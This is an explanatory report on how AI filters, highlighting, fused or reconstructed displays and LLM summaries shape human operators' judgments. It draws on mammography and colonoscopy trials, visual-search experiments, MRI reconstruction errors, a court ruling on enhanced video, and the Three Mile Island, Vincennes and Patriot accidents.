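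Lång and colleagues also tried to make use of prevalence by showing radiologists the score, expecting it to make them more cautious about dismissing high-risk images and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. The results fit this idea but can't confirm it, because the AI group got the scores, the marks and the new allocation of readers together. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the system had placed in the riskiest 1%, so they didn't simply obey it.

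MASAI is the best case for filtering partly because its filter was mild. At least one radiologist still looked at every image, and the AI removed only the second look. In the earlier example, this would mean that every satellite frame still reached an officer. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* quotes a statement by Jessie Gommers that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI". The trial also tested one AI system and one type of mammography machine, in one country, with mostly experienced radiologists.

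### How the trial could count its misses

The researchers could count missed cancers because women with cancers that screening misses usually develop symptoms and are diagnosed later, and a regional registry records the diagnosis whatever score the AI gave. The researchers waited at least two years for these diagnoses. They also had a control group, which let them judge whether 82 interval cancers was a high or low number. The same 16 radiologists read images for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the result.

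Other precautions limited the harm a bad filter could do. The researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 per 1,000 women, and they monitored recall rates throughout for signs of a drop in detection. Examinations that the software failed to score went to ordinary double reading.

Data from Norway show why follow-up is important here. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* is a retrospective study of the AI scores of 1,254 breast cancers. Of the 949 cancers found at screening, only 26 (under 3%) had scores of 1 to 7, compared with 109 (36%) of the 305 interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screenings. Counting only the cancers found at screening would have made the low-scoring images seem almost free of cancer.

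An upgrade can also look better than it is when it is judged only on the cancers that screening found. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of the AI used in MASAI gave its top score to 93.5% of those cancers, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share barely changed, going from 45.0% to 44.5%.

Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of misses, since some were not visible or not yet present at screening. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. The number of misses counted also depends on how long researchers follow the women. In the study of Google's system, which followed them for 39 months, the first radiologist to read the images had a sensitivity of only 43.7%, compared with 54.1% for the AI.

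In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, researchers searched for missed cancers instead of waiting for them to appear. Gudmundsson (2026) explains in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* that MRI finds more tumours than mammography but takes too many resources to offer to everyone. The researchers therefore used AI to identify high-risk women among those with normal mammograms. In this group, the rate of "early detection failure" among women who had an MRI was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't, according to Hall (2026) in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*. A targeted search like this finds many more misses per check than a random sample would, but it can't measure the overall miss rate because it excludes women with low AI scores.

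Most filters have nothing like a cancer registry to reveal what they missed. If an intelligence agency's software passes over a real bomb threat in a chat, the agency may find out only if the bomb goes off and somebody traces the attack back to the chat. If software ranks a frame showing a school bus too low for the officer to open, the mistake may come to light only after a strike. A military could still create a control group in an exercise by having a second team go through every frame without the filter, but that team would be searching for rare targets and would miss some too.

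## Highlighting: effects on attention and on unaided skill

Highlighting leaves the source data on the screen, so the officer can still see a school bus that the software has not marked. But people look at a scene differently once software has marked part of it, and they may stop looking sooner.

### How a mark shortens the search

A simple model of visual search accounts for much of the benefit. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, describes a searcher who checks objects one at a time and stops on finding the target. The search takes about *a + tN/2* seconds, where *N* is the number of other objects, *t* is the time to inspect and reject one, and *a* is the time to confirm the target and respond. On average, the searcher checks half of the other objects before finding the target. If there is no target, the searcher checks everything, which takes *a + tN*. With a perfect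 cue, the time falls to *a + t*, because the searcher inspects only one object.

Suppose there are 40 other objects, each takes a quarter of a second to check, and responding takes one second. An unaided searcher needs about six seconds to find the target, or 11 seconds to conclude there isn't one. With the cue, the search takes 1.25 seconds. The model is crude, because a bright or oddly coloured object can catch the eye without any checking, but Warden considers it a reasonable approximation.

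The savings in experiments are smaller but still large. In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues tested 25 people wearing a headset that overlays graphics on the real world. Finding a particular toy-block model among 32 placed around a room took them 10.2 seconds on average without help and 4.87 seconds when an arrow pointed to it. Errors fell from 18.8% to 7.3%, which was only just statistically significant. A small map with the model's position highlighted cut the time to 6.67 seconds. A picture of the model barely helped (9.21 seconds), so knowing where to look helped much more than a reminder of what to look for.

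The search model also implies that an accurate cue makes a searcher less likely to see objects other than the target. An unaided searcher who checks objects in random order will, on average, look at about half of the others before finding the target, so a school bus among them has roughly an even chance of being seen. A searcher who follows an accurate cue looks only at the target, so the chance of looking at the bus falls almost to zero, even if the searcher is just as alert as before.

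Researchers usually attribute such misses to attentional tunnelling, attending so closely to one marked place or channel that other important things are missed. Stopping the search early would cause many of the same misses, but it needs a different remedy. Requiring officers to keep searching after they have dealt with the marked vehicles would help those who stop too soon, but it would do much less for an officer who looks at the bus without noticing it.

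### Measuring the benefit and the cost

A fair test of highlighting compares how often people find things with and without the marks, separately for three groups:

- *Marked targets* are those the system has picked out correctly.
- *Unmarked targets* are of the kind the system looks for, but it has failed to mark them.
- *Unexpected targets* matter to the operator, but are rare or of a kind the system does not look for.

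Highlighting raises detection of marked targets but may lower detection of unmarked ones. Suppose an officer searches images that contain 1,000 military vehicles, and the software marks 900 of them. Without marks, the officer finds 70% of all the vehicles. With marks, the officer finds 95% of the marked vehicles but only 50% of the unmarked ones.

| | Found without marks | Found with marks |
|---|---|---|
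| 900 vehicles that the software marks | 630 | 855 |
| 100 vehicles that it fails to mark | 70 | 50 |
| Total | 700 | 905 |

The software clearly helps the officer find vehicles, even though the officer now misses half of those it leaves unmarked. It raises detection by 25 percentage points for marked vehicles and lowers it by 20 points for the rest, so at these rates the officer would find more vehicles in total as long as the software marked more than 44% of them.

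This calculation does not include school buses. If the officer used to notice seven buses out of ten and now notices five, the total number of vehicles found will not show the drop. To measure it, evaluators have to place unexpected objects in the images and count how many people report them. Few do, partly because it is hard to surprise the same person twice.

### Unexpected targets in military displays

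Some of the most direct evidence comes from research for the US Army on helmet-mounted displays. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) seated 16 people, half of them military, in a small room with hilly terrain projected on the walls. Acting as scouts, the participants searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines, and reported the direction of each one they found. A simulated helmet display pointed an arrow towards every tank and half of the mines, and replaced the arrow with a lock-on symbol when the target came into view. The cues were always correct, and none pointed to the soldiers being searched for.

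Mines were the only targets that appeared both with and without cues. Participants found the cued ones much faster, though not significantly more often.

On one trial in ten, the scene also contained a nuclear device, close to either a tank or a soldier. Participants knew that it might appear and that reporting it took priority, and it had more contrast than the other targets. They found it 72% of the time when it was near an uncued soldier, but 53% of the time when it was near a cued tank. Military and civilian participants showed the same pattern, so field training seems to have offered little protection, although eight people are too few to be sure.

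Tunnelling probably doesn't explain all of the 19-point difference. Participants could report only one object per trial, and the scene went dark once they reported it. The cue helped them find the tank sooner, which left less time to notice the device. A real scout could report the tank and keep looking. The experiment also had no uncued tanks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the cue from the difference between a tank and a soldier.

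The study also compared two kinds of symbols, ones that stayed aligned with the terrain as the wearer's head moved and ones that stayed in a fixed place on the display. Participants with the aligned symbols found more of the devices near soldiers, with a similar but nonsignificant trend for devices near tanks. However, they were less accurate at telling friendly targets from enemy ones. Yeh and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they note that a symbol drawn over a target can hide details the scout needs, such as the direction a tank is facing. A box or label on a targeting screen could also hide details the user needs to judge whether the thing inside it is a military vehicle.

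Yeh, Wickens and Seagull's 1999 work on helmet cueing was part of a series that also compared helmet displays with displays that users had to look down at. According to Warden and colleagues, cues worked better on the helmet display throughout the series, but the overlaid graphics made small uncued targets harder to detect.

### Wrong cues and rare threats

Real software also marks the wrong things. Yeh and Wickens studied this in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001). Sixteen military personnel flew a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets, some of which the system cued. The cues were either always correct or correct 75% of the time. Yeh (2000) reports in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* that cues helped people find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. People found more of the unexpected targets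 when the cues were only partly reliable.

The likely reason is that people who can't rely on the cue have to look around, and so see other things. If so, making a highlighting system more accurate may worsen the tunnelling, much as Bainbridge expected the most successful automation to need the greatest investment in training. A test of an early, error-prone version may therefore underestimate how much users will overlook with a more accurate one.

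Accurate cues also seem to encourage people to follow the occasional wrong one. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 56 people searched a room containing 48 objects, some with the help of imperfect cues. Warden cites this experiment among those in which people tended to follow automation blindly when it was wrong. She found the same tendency in three experiments of her own, which used a wide desktop display, an augmented-reality headset and a moving scene in virtual reality. The tendency was slightly stronger when people had two cues, one for the general direction and one for the exact place.

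Warden's experiments also included an uncued, high-priority target that participants had less reason to expect. Participants with cues tended to miss it more often than those without, but she describes this result only as a trend. She found clearer evidence of automation bias towards the wrong cues.

In *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, Nicoll (2024) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. Participants played a video game that involved watching a scene and clicking on threats. Cues could mark the common threats but never a rare one. In the first experiment, the rare threat appeared repeatedly to each participant. Cues improved performance on the common threats, and the predicted drop in performance on the rare one was again only a trend, although eye tracking showed sizable differences in how much people attended to cued characters.

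In the second experiment, the rare threat appeared only once, and each participant played in only one condition. People with cues missed it more often than people without them, even when the cues carried no useful information. A third experiment repeated this in virtual reality. Informative cues had much the same effect as before, but people with uninformative cues now did about as well as those without any. Nicoll concludes that useful cues draw attention to themselves, while useless ones add clutter, which may cause misses depending on the scene.

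People who have seen a rare threat several times learn to look for it, so experiments that repeat the threat probably underestimate how much highlighting reduces detection of truly unexpected targets. Presenting the threat only once avoids this problem but yields a single hit or miss per participant, so measuring the loss precisely requires many more people. The gain for marked targets is large and consistent across these experiments. Several also show a loss for unexpected targets, but its size depends heavily on the set-up, and nobody has measured it in operational use.

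### Missing marks on mammograms

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on medical images. If it leaves a cancer unmarked, readers may take the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing is there.

It is reasonable, to some extent, for radiologists to spend less time on images that the software leaves unmarked. Suppose five in 1,000 women have a visible cancer, and the software marks 90% of the images with cancer and 10% of the others. About one marked image in 23 then contains a cancer, compared with about one unmarked image in 1,800. But a radiologist who spends less time on the unmarked images will also miss more of the cancers among them. Highlighting then begins to act like a filter, through the radiologist's own attention.

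Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues tested this in 2004 with mammograms that included many cancers the software had failed to mark. Readers who had the software's output found fewer of these cancers than readers who saw the same mammograms without it. The two groups were different readers, and the set contained far more software failures than a clinic would see. The experiment is good evidence that missing marks can mislead readers, but it doesn't show how many cancers a screening programme would miss for this reason.

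A later review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning supports this. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when AI suggestions were wrong or the AI missed a cancer, but notes that this evidence comes from smaller or non-randomised studies. The randomised MASAI trial, in which radiologists could see marks on the riskier images, found more cancers with AI, so the procedure as a whole more than made up for any cancers missed because marks were absent.

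### Boxes around polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps, mostly while withdrawing it. Detection software draws a box around suspected polyps on the live video. Adenomas are a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, and the usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

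Randomised trials have found that the aid substantially raises the adenoma detection rate. In a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, the rate rose from 40.4% without the aid to 54.8% with it. Wang and colleagues found a rise from 20.3% to 29.1% among 1,058 patients. Most of the additional adenomas were small. In Repici's trial, the rate rose from 26.5% to 33.7% for adenomas of 5 mm or less, and from 5.8% to 10.6% for those of 6 to 9 mm. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

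Marks also lead doctors to remove more growths that may not need removal. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of AI in colonoscopy, reports that doctors using the aid removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps. Removing these may add pathology costs and worry patients without preventing any cancer. The examination took nine seconds longer, which the review considers unimportant.

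These trials don't directly show how often doctors miss polyps that the software fails to mark. An examination counts as a success if the doctor finds at least one adenoma, even if the doctor finds a marked one and overlooks an unmarked one. However, the review also reports that doctors miss a smaller share of adenomas when they use the software, especially among the smallest. If they do overlook more unmarked adenomas, they seem to find enough additional marked ones to more than make up for it.

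An eye-tracking study suggests that detection aids may change how doctors search. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Troya and colleagues found that viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when the aid was on. The viewers may have searched more efficiently because the box drew their eyes straight to the polyp, or they may have partly stopped searching. We can't tell which from the distance alone. In a real examination, the doctor also has to steer the camera to bring hidden parts of the bowel wall into view, and the software can't mark a polyp that the camera never reaches.

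### Detection without the aid after long use

If people search less thoroughly when they have marks, they may continue to do so when the marks are gone. Budzyń and colleagues reported evidence of this in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They studied experienced endoscopists, the doctors who carry out these examinations, at four centres in Poland that had introduced a detection aid. The endoscopists then used the aid in some examinations but not others. The study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the aid was introduced with 648 from the three months after.

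The adenoma detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 10.5). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but its true size could be much smaller or larger than six points.

The study was observational, and its main difficulty is that the examinations before and after took place in different months with different patients. The researchers could adjust for characteristics such as age and sex, but not for everything that might have changed. If the clinics had become busier, for instance, tired or hurried doctors would have found fewer adenomas with or without AI. The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who worked through the same months without ever using the aid.

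Even if the aid did cause the fall, the endoscopists may have come to rely on a box appearing and searched less carefully when the aid was unavailable, rather than lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise a polyp. A hospital could correct less careful searching with reminders or a change in routine, whereas a loss of skill would require practice.

Pedersen and colleagues tested a different sequence at three clinics in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists each worked without the aid, then with it, then without it again, and performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total. Before the study, seven had done between 100 and 1,000 examinations and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

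| | Before the aid | With the aid | After removal of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The aid helped the less experienced endoscopists while they had it. The experienced ones showed no significant change, and two earlier studies of routine practice also found no gain for experienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that such doctors may be less willing to use the software. Some endoscopists have found its sound signal disturbing, and false marks can be tiring.

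After the aid was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The less experienced group's rate looks higher in the table, but the three endoscopists in that group who found polyps least often at the start did a combined 56 examinations in the last phase, compared with 299 in the first. When the researchers allowed for differences between endoscopists, the rise almost disappeared. They had expected the improvement to last, but found no sign that the aid had taught anyone to spot more polyps without it.

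The two studies can be compared using odds ratios, where 1 means no change in the odds of finding something. The Polish fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is an odds ratio of about 0.73. For the experienced Norwegian endoscopists, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The interval narrowly excludes a loss as large as the Polish one but includes smaller losses.

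The comparison is rough, partly because the Polish study counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian one left out polyps under 5 mm. Much of the difference the aid has made has been among these small polyps. Endoscopists also estimated the sizes themselves. The less experienced group's patients were older in the last phase, and older patients have more polyps. That group was also, on average, about seven months into the study in the first phase and nearly 24 months in the last, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

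Three of the six experienced endoscopists found polyps less often after using the aid than before, and three found them more often. One endoscopist's detection rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, though the second did only 47 examinations in the last phase. A hospital would therefore struggle to tell from a few months' records whether a particular doctor had become worse.

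Two other studies count against a general loss of skill, though neither is strong evidence. Okumura and colleagues found that detection rates without the aid did not fall in the three years after a hospital adopted it, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better quality measures for endoscopists trained with the aid than for those trained conventionally. That study followed only six endoscopists, so a single talented trainee could have changed the result.

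Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their findings may differ from the Polish study's because the Polish endoscopists were still using the aid in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Any harm to unaided detection may therefore fade once people stop using the aid. This explanation is plausible, but it is more reassuring for a hospital that gives up the software than for one that keeps it. If the software breaks down, doctors will have to work without it while they are still used to having it, as the Polish endoscopists did when they found fewer adenomas.

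## Fused and reconstructed displays: inferences shown as observations

A fused or reconstructed display shows the software's estimate in place of the sensor readings. By contrast, when software draws a box around a polyp, the doctor can still see the camera's video. An aircraft symbol on a map or a sharp image of a brain slice looks like something the equipment recorded, but part of it is inferred, and the operator usually can't tell which part by looking.

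### From several sensors to one symbol

Sensor fusion in an air-defence system typically takes five steps, and the operator may lose something at each.

| Step | What the software does | What the symbol may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Decides which signals are strong enough to count as objects | Signals just below the threshold |
| Associate | Decides which detections belong to the same object | Disagreement between sensors, or a doubtful match |
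| Track | Joins detections over time and estimates position and speed | The age of the last real reading |
| Classify | Assigns a type, such as airliner or fighter | How likely the other types were |
| Draw | Puts one symbol and a short label on the map | Whatever doesn't fit on the label |

Suppose one radar puts an aircraft 10.0 km away, with a typical error of 0.1 km, and another puts it 10.6 km away, with a typical error of 0.3 km. The standard method weights each reading by one over the square of its error, so the first counts nine times as much as the second. The fused distance is (9 × 10.0 + 10.6)/10, or 10.06 km, and its calculated error is about 0.095 km, which is smaller than either radar's. The calculated error would be the same if both radars had read 10.0 km, because it depends only on the radars' typical errors and not on how far apart their readings are.

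A good association step keeps readings separate if they differ too much. But 0.6 km is only about twice the difference that these errors typically produce, so many systems would merge the readings, and the operator would see one aircraft even if there were two.

Tracking software hides the age of its data because it moves the symbol between readings, usually by assuming that the aircraft has kept its course and speed. At 380 knots, an aircraft covers nearly 2 km in ten seconds, so a turn during a ten-second gap can put the symbol well away from the aircraft. Classification software also hides uncertainty. A system that assigns a 60% probability to a fighter and 40% to an airliner may show the same label as one that assigns 99% to a fighter, unless its designers chose to display the probability. Designers of targeting software that combines many sources have to make the same kinds of choice.

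### Filling in an image from too few measurements

Image reconstruction works backwards from measurements to the scene that produced them. The usual formula is *y = Ax + n*, where *y* is the measurements, *A* describes how the sensor turns a scene into measurements, *x* is the scene and *n* is noise. The software must estimate *x* from *y* and a good description of *A*. If there are fewer measurements than pixels, many scenes fit the same measurements.

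A noiseless sensor might report only the average brightness of two pixels. A reading of 5 would fit both the scene (5, 5), in which the pixels are equally bright, and the scene (0, 10), in which one is black and the other very bright. The reading favours neither scene, so the choice has to come from the software's assumptions, which an AI model learns in training.

Suppose that 95% of the training scenes with this reading were (5, 5) and 5% were (0, 10). A model that picks the most likely scene will always produce (5, 5). It will be right 95% of the time and wrong for every patient whose scan contains the bright spot, which could be the tumour the doctor is looking for. A model trained mostly on scenes with bright spots would instead add bright spots that aren't there. Checking the output against the measurement won't reveal either error, because both scenes average 5.

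Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) faces this problem because complete measurement is too slow. A fully sampled scan would take several hours, according to *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026), whereas patients typically spend a few minutes in the scanner. The software has to fill in the missing measurements using a prior, a set of assumptions about what such images look like. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) describes reconstruction as a balance between this prior and the acquired data. Hand-written priors can smooth away fine structures, but the loss may be visible. Designers can reduce this loss by weakening the prior, but this leaves more artefacts in the image.

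Errors from learned priors can be harder to notice. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) points out that medical professionals can often recognise older kinds of artefact as imaging errors. Deep-learning methods occasionally add false structures or remove real ones, and the result can pass for normal anatomy. When it does, a radiologist has no visible warning, such as streaks across the image, that something is wrong.

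In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019; journal version 2020), Vegard Antun and colleagues found that deep learning typically gave unstable reconstructions. An almost invisible change in the input could cause severe artefacts, and a small feature such as a tumour could disappear from the output. The networks they tested are now old, but the ambiguity in the measurements remains.

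*Triggering hallucinations* reproduces two examples from earlier work. In one, the reconstruction added a sulcus (a groove in the surface of the brain) that was not in the original. In the other, it removed the evidence of a torn meniscus (a piece of cartilage in the knee). The paper also deliberately provokes such errors in state-of-the-art models and tries to detect them with standard measures of image quality. Measures that average over a whole image are unlikely to detect much, because removing a small feature hardly changes the average. A tear covering 40 pixels, for example, takes up about 0.04% of a 320 by 320 pixel image.

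Neither the examples nor the provoked errors show how often this happens to patients. Researchers can look for invented detail by taking a full scan, discarding most of the measurements, reconstructing the image from the rest and comparing the two. Clinics can't make this comparison because they don't have the full scan. As a partial remedy, *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* suggests reconstructing several types of MRI image of the same patient together. A false feature is then less likely to appear in only one of them, as long as the method doesn't copy features from one image to another.

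### The enhanced video in *Washington v. Puloka*

In 2024, a Washington State court had to decide whether a jury should see a reconstructed view of a shooting. Joshua Puloka was accused of shooting five people, three of whom died, outside a Seattle-area bar in 2021. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, a bystander's unaltered ten-second smartphone video was already in evidence when the defence asked to show an AI-enhanced version as well. The defence's expert argued that the original had low resolution and a lot of motion blur.

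Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version on 29 March. Bloomberg Law's *Judge's AI Video Rejection Evokes Broader Tech Evidence Issues* reports that he found the model altered pixels by opaque methods and that nobody had validated or peer-reviewed it. He applied the Frye test, which requires a new scientific method to have general acceptance in the relevant field. Topaz Labs' software was popular with film-makers, but Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that the judge took the relevant field to be forensic video analysis, which had not accepted the software. He also feared "a muddling of eyewitness testimony", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024).

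One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts or establish that any particular detail in the video was false. The judge treated the lack of validation as enough to exclude the video, and the jurors lost little because they still had the original. An operator seldom has anyone to screen images before they are displayed, and may not have the originals either.

### Synthetic vision in the cockpit

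A synthetic vision system goes further by drawing terrain that no camera is capturing, using the aircraft's position and a stored database. Pilots always get what Deutsch and Pew, in *Examining New Flight Deck Technology Using Human Performance Modeling*, call a "clear day" view, even at night or in cloud. This helps pilots flying near mountains. In a simulator experiment, sixteen commercial pilots kept to their flight path better with synthetic vision when their workload was low, but the gain was less evident when it was high.

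A hazard that is missing from the database, such as a new mast or a vehicle on the runway, does not appear in the picture. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and Amy Alexander examined simulator studies in which something unexpected obstructed or endangered the flight path. Pilots missed these hazards often enough to cause concern, and missed more when a compelling three-dimensional display attracted their attention.

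The display can thus do harm both by omitting the hazard and by keeping the pilot from looking out of the window, where the hazard might be visible. Deutsch and Pew describe a simulation in which adding a separate synthetic vision display led pilots to spend more time looking at the displays of the aircraft's attitude (its pitch and roll) and less at the navigation display. Wickens (2005), in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, lists compelling 3-D displays among several causes of tunnelling and discusses how far laboratory results carry over to real accidents. A reminder to look outside would help in clear weather but not in cloud, when pilots need synthetic vision most, because there is nothing to see outside.

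### Three Mile Island

Designers can present an inference as an observation without AI or even a screen. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed to release pressure, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for over two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed.

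They then made a second inference from a correct reading. The water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system, was high, and their training had made them wary of letting the system fill completely, so they cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100. But the pressurizer level was a poor guide to how much water covered the core, and much of the core was uncovered for long periods. The Commission concluded that leaving the emergency flow alone would have prevented the damage, even with the valve open.

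Other readings conflicted with the light, and the Commission faulted the operators for not heeding them. But more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments were off scale. The printer that recorded the alarms fell hours behind. The same type of valve had already stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, where operators also interfered with the emergency cooling. The reactor's supplier and the regulator both investigated that incident, but neither told other plants what their operators should do.

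### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was carrying about 290 people, over the Persian Gulf. The ship's Aegis system, which combined radar with other data, had followed the airliner from take-off. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found from the system's recordings that the aircraft climbed steadily throughout. It was at almost 13,000 feet when the ship fired. But in the last minute, crew members reported that it was descending towards them and gaining speed.

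The crew's belief that the airliner was a fighter began with a radio reply wrongly attributed to it. The accident is often described as one in which the machine was right and the people were wrong, which is true of the altitude but leaves out this error. Aircraft transponders reply to coded radio queries, and Mode II replies come from military aircraft. The identification supervisor's equipment picked up a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the airliner on his console, but his query equipment didn't automatically follow the selected aircraft. It was still receiving replies from near Bandar Abbas, the joint civil and military airfield the airliner had left. The inquiry concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, with atmospheric conditions carrying the signal unusually far.

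A person, not the Aegis computer, attached the Mode II code to the airliner. The crew repeated the match over the ship's internal circuits, and an operator then typed "F-14" as a label on the large display in front of the captain. After that, the label looked like any other information on the screen. The airliner's track number had also changed from 4474 to 4131, and 4474 later referred to an aircraft about 110 nautical miles away. One operator called up the old number for five seconds, although the inquiry found that no mix-up between tracks had occurred in the data link.

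The large display couldn't show altitude in real time, so officers had to check a separate readout on their own consoles. The captain was fighting a gun battle with Iranian boats and relied on his staff for information about aircraft. His chief air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on a readout in front of him but passed on the reports of a descent without looking at it. The inquiry thought the officer who made the reports might have mixed up range and altitude, and medical officers suggested that under stress he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected.

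Senior commanders disagreed about how much this mattered. General Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since an unidentified aircraft was still closing on the ship and not answering warnings. He nevertheless recommended that the large display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft not to be a threat, but his ship was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for it.

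### The Patriot losses

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile. The one mistaken for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, according to Ministry of Defence findings quoted in The Register (2004). The other was a US Navy jet returning to an aircraft carrier.

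The classification itself was wrong, and there was little to correct it. The transponder system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Links to other radars were too weak for the batteries to compare tracks reliably, and the Board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone". Engagements were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened the officers' ability to maintain situation awareness.

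The Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, compared with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. A classifier that recognised all nine missiles and mislabelled only one flight in 10,000 would still label about four friendly aircraft as missiles, so nearly a third of its missile labels would be wrong. A crew looking at a single label could not tell whether it was correct.

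### Different errors, different remedies

| Accident | What was true | What the equipment indicated | What else the crew could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The valve was open | The command to close it had gone out | Other instruments, some of them hard to see or off their scales |
| USS Vincennes | A climbing airliner | The correct altitude on consoles, and a typed "F-14" label on the large display | The altitude readouts and the computer's transponder data |
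| Patriot | Friendly aircraft | Enemy missiles | Very little |

At Three Mile Island, a sensor on the valve would have prevented the first false inference. Training could also have helped, because other readings contradicted the light. On the Vincennes, the crew needed to see the altitude without switching displays. They also needed to see that the "F-14" label came from a single transponder reply that the computer had never matched to the aircraft. The inquiry said that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's own data, so greater trust in the computer might have saved the airliner.

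The Patriot crews already trusted their software, so greater trust would have been the wrong lesson. The Board recommended giving operators more control over the system, along with changes to its software, displays and training. More control would be of limited use without the other changes. A crew with the right to refuse but the same information could have held fire because so many friendly aircraft were flying, but it would have been making the same guess about every label, including the nine that were correct.

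## AI summaries of records and of other AI systems' work

A written summary hides its sources, as a fused aircraft symbol does. The operator usually can't tell which parts of the record the software used, shortened or left out. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now summarize patients' notes, scientific papers, product reviews and the work of other AI systems. They can omit facts, shift the emphasis among those they keep, drop qualifications such as "probably", and add details that the record doesn't contain.

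### Two accurate summaries of one log

Suppose analysts keep this log of a building that an officer is considering as a target.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 05:10 | Two men carry four long crates into the building |
| 05:40 | A man with a rifle stands at the gate for ten minutes, then walks away |
| 06:15 | A pickup parks behind the building; it may be one seen at a militia checkpoint yesterday |
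| 06:50 | A woman unlocks the front door and sweeps the steps |
| 07:05 | Two men load four long crates into the pickup, which drives off |
| 07:20 | Cloud blocks the camera for ten minutes |
| 07:35 | A minibus stops at the front; about 12 people, most of them small, go inside |
| 07:50 | The woman closes the front door |

*Summary A:* Early this morning, two men carried four long crates into the building, and a man with a rifle stood at the gate. A pickup, possibly one seen at a militia checkpoint yesterday, parked behind it.

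*Summary B:* Two men took four long crates away from the building at 07:05. At 07:35, about 12 people, most of them small, arrived by minibus and went inside.

An officer who reads only summary A has grounds to ask for a strike, while one who reads only summary B will probably call it off, since the crates have gone and the building may be full of children. Both summaries would pass an accuracy check because every statement in them matches the log. There are 56 ways to pick three entries out of eight, and any of them could make an accurate summary, but 35 leave out the minibus.

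A longer summary could mention all eight entries and still mislead by opening with the rifle and ending with the minibus. If summary A dropped "may be", it would present a guess about the pickup as fact. If it called the crates "weapons crates", it would add a detail that nobody recorded. An officer could catch either of these last two errors by checking the sentence against the log, but an omission leaves no sentence to check.

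### Claims broader than the research

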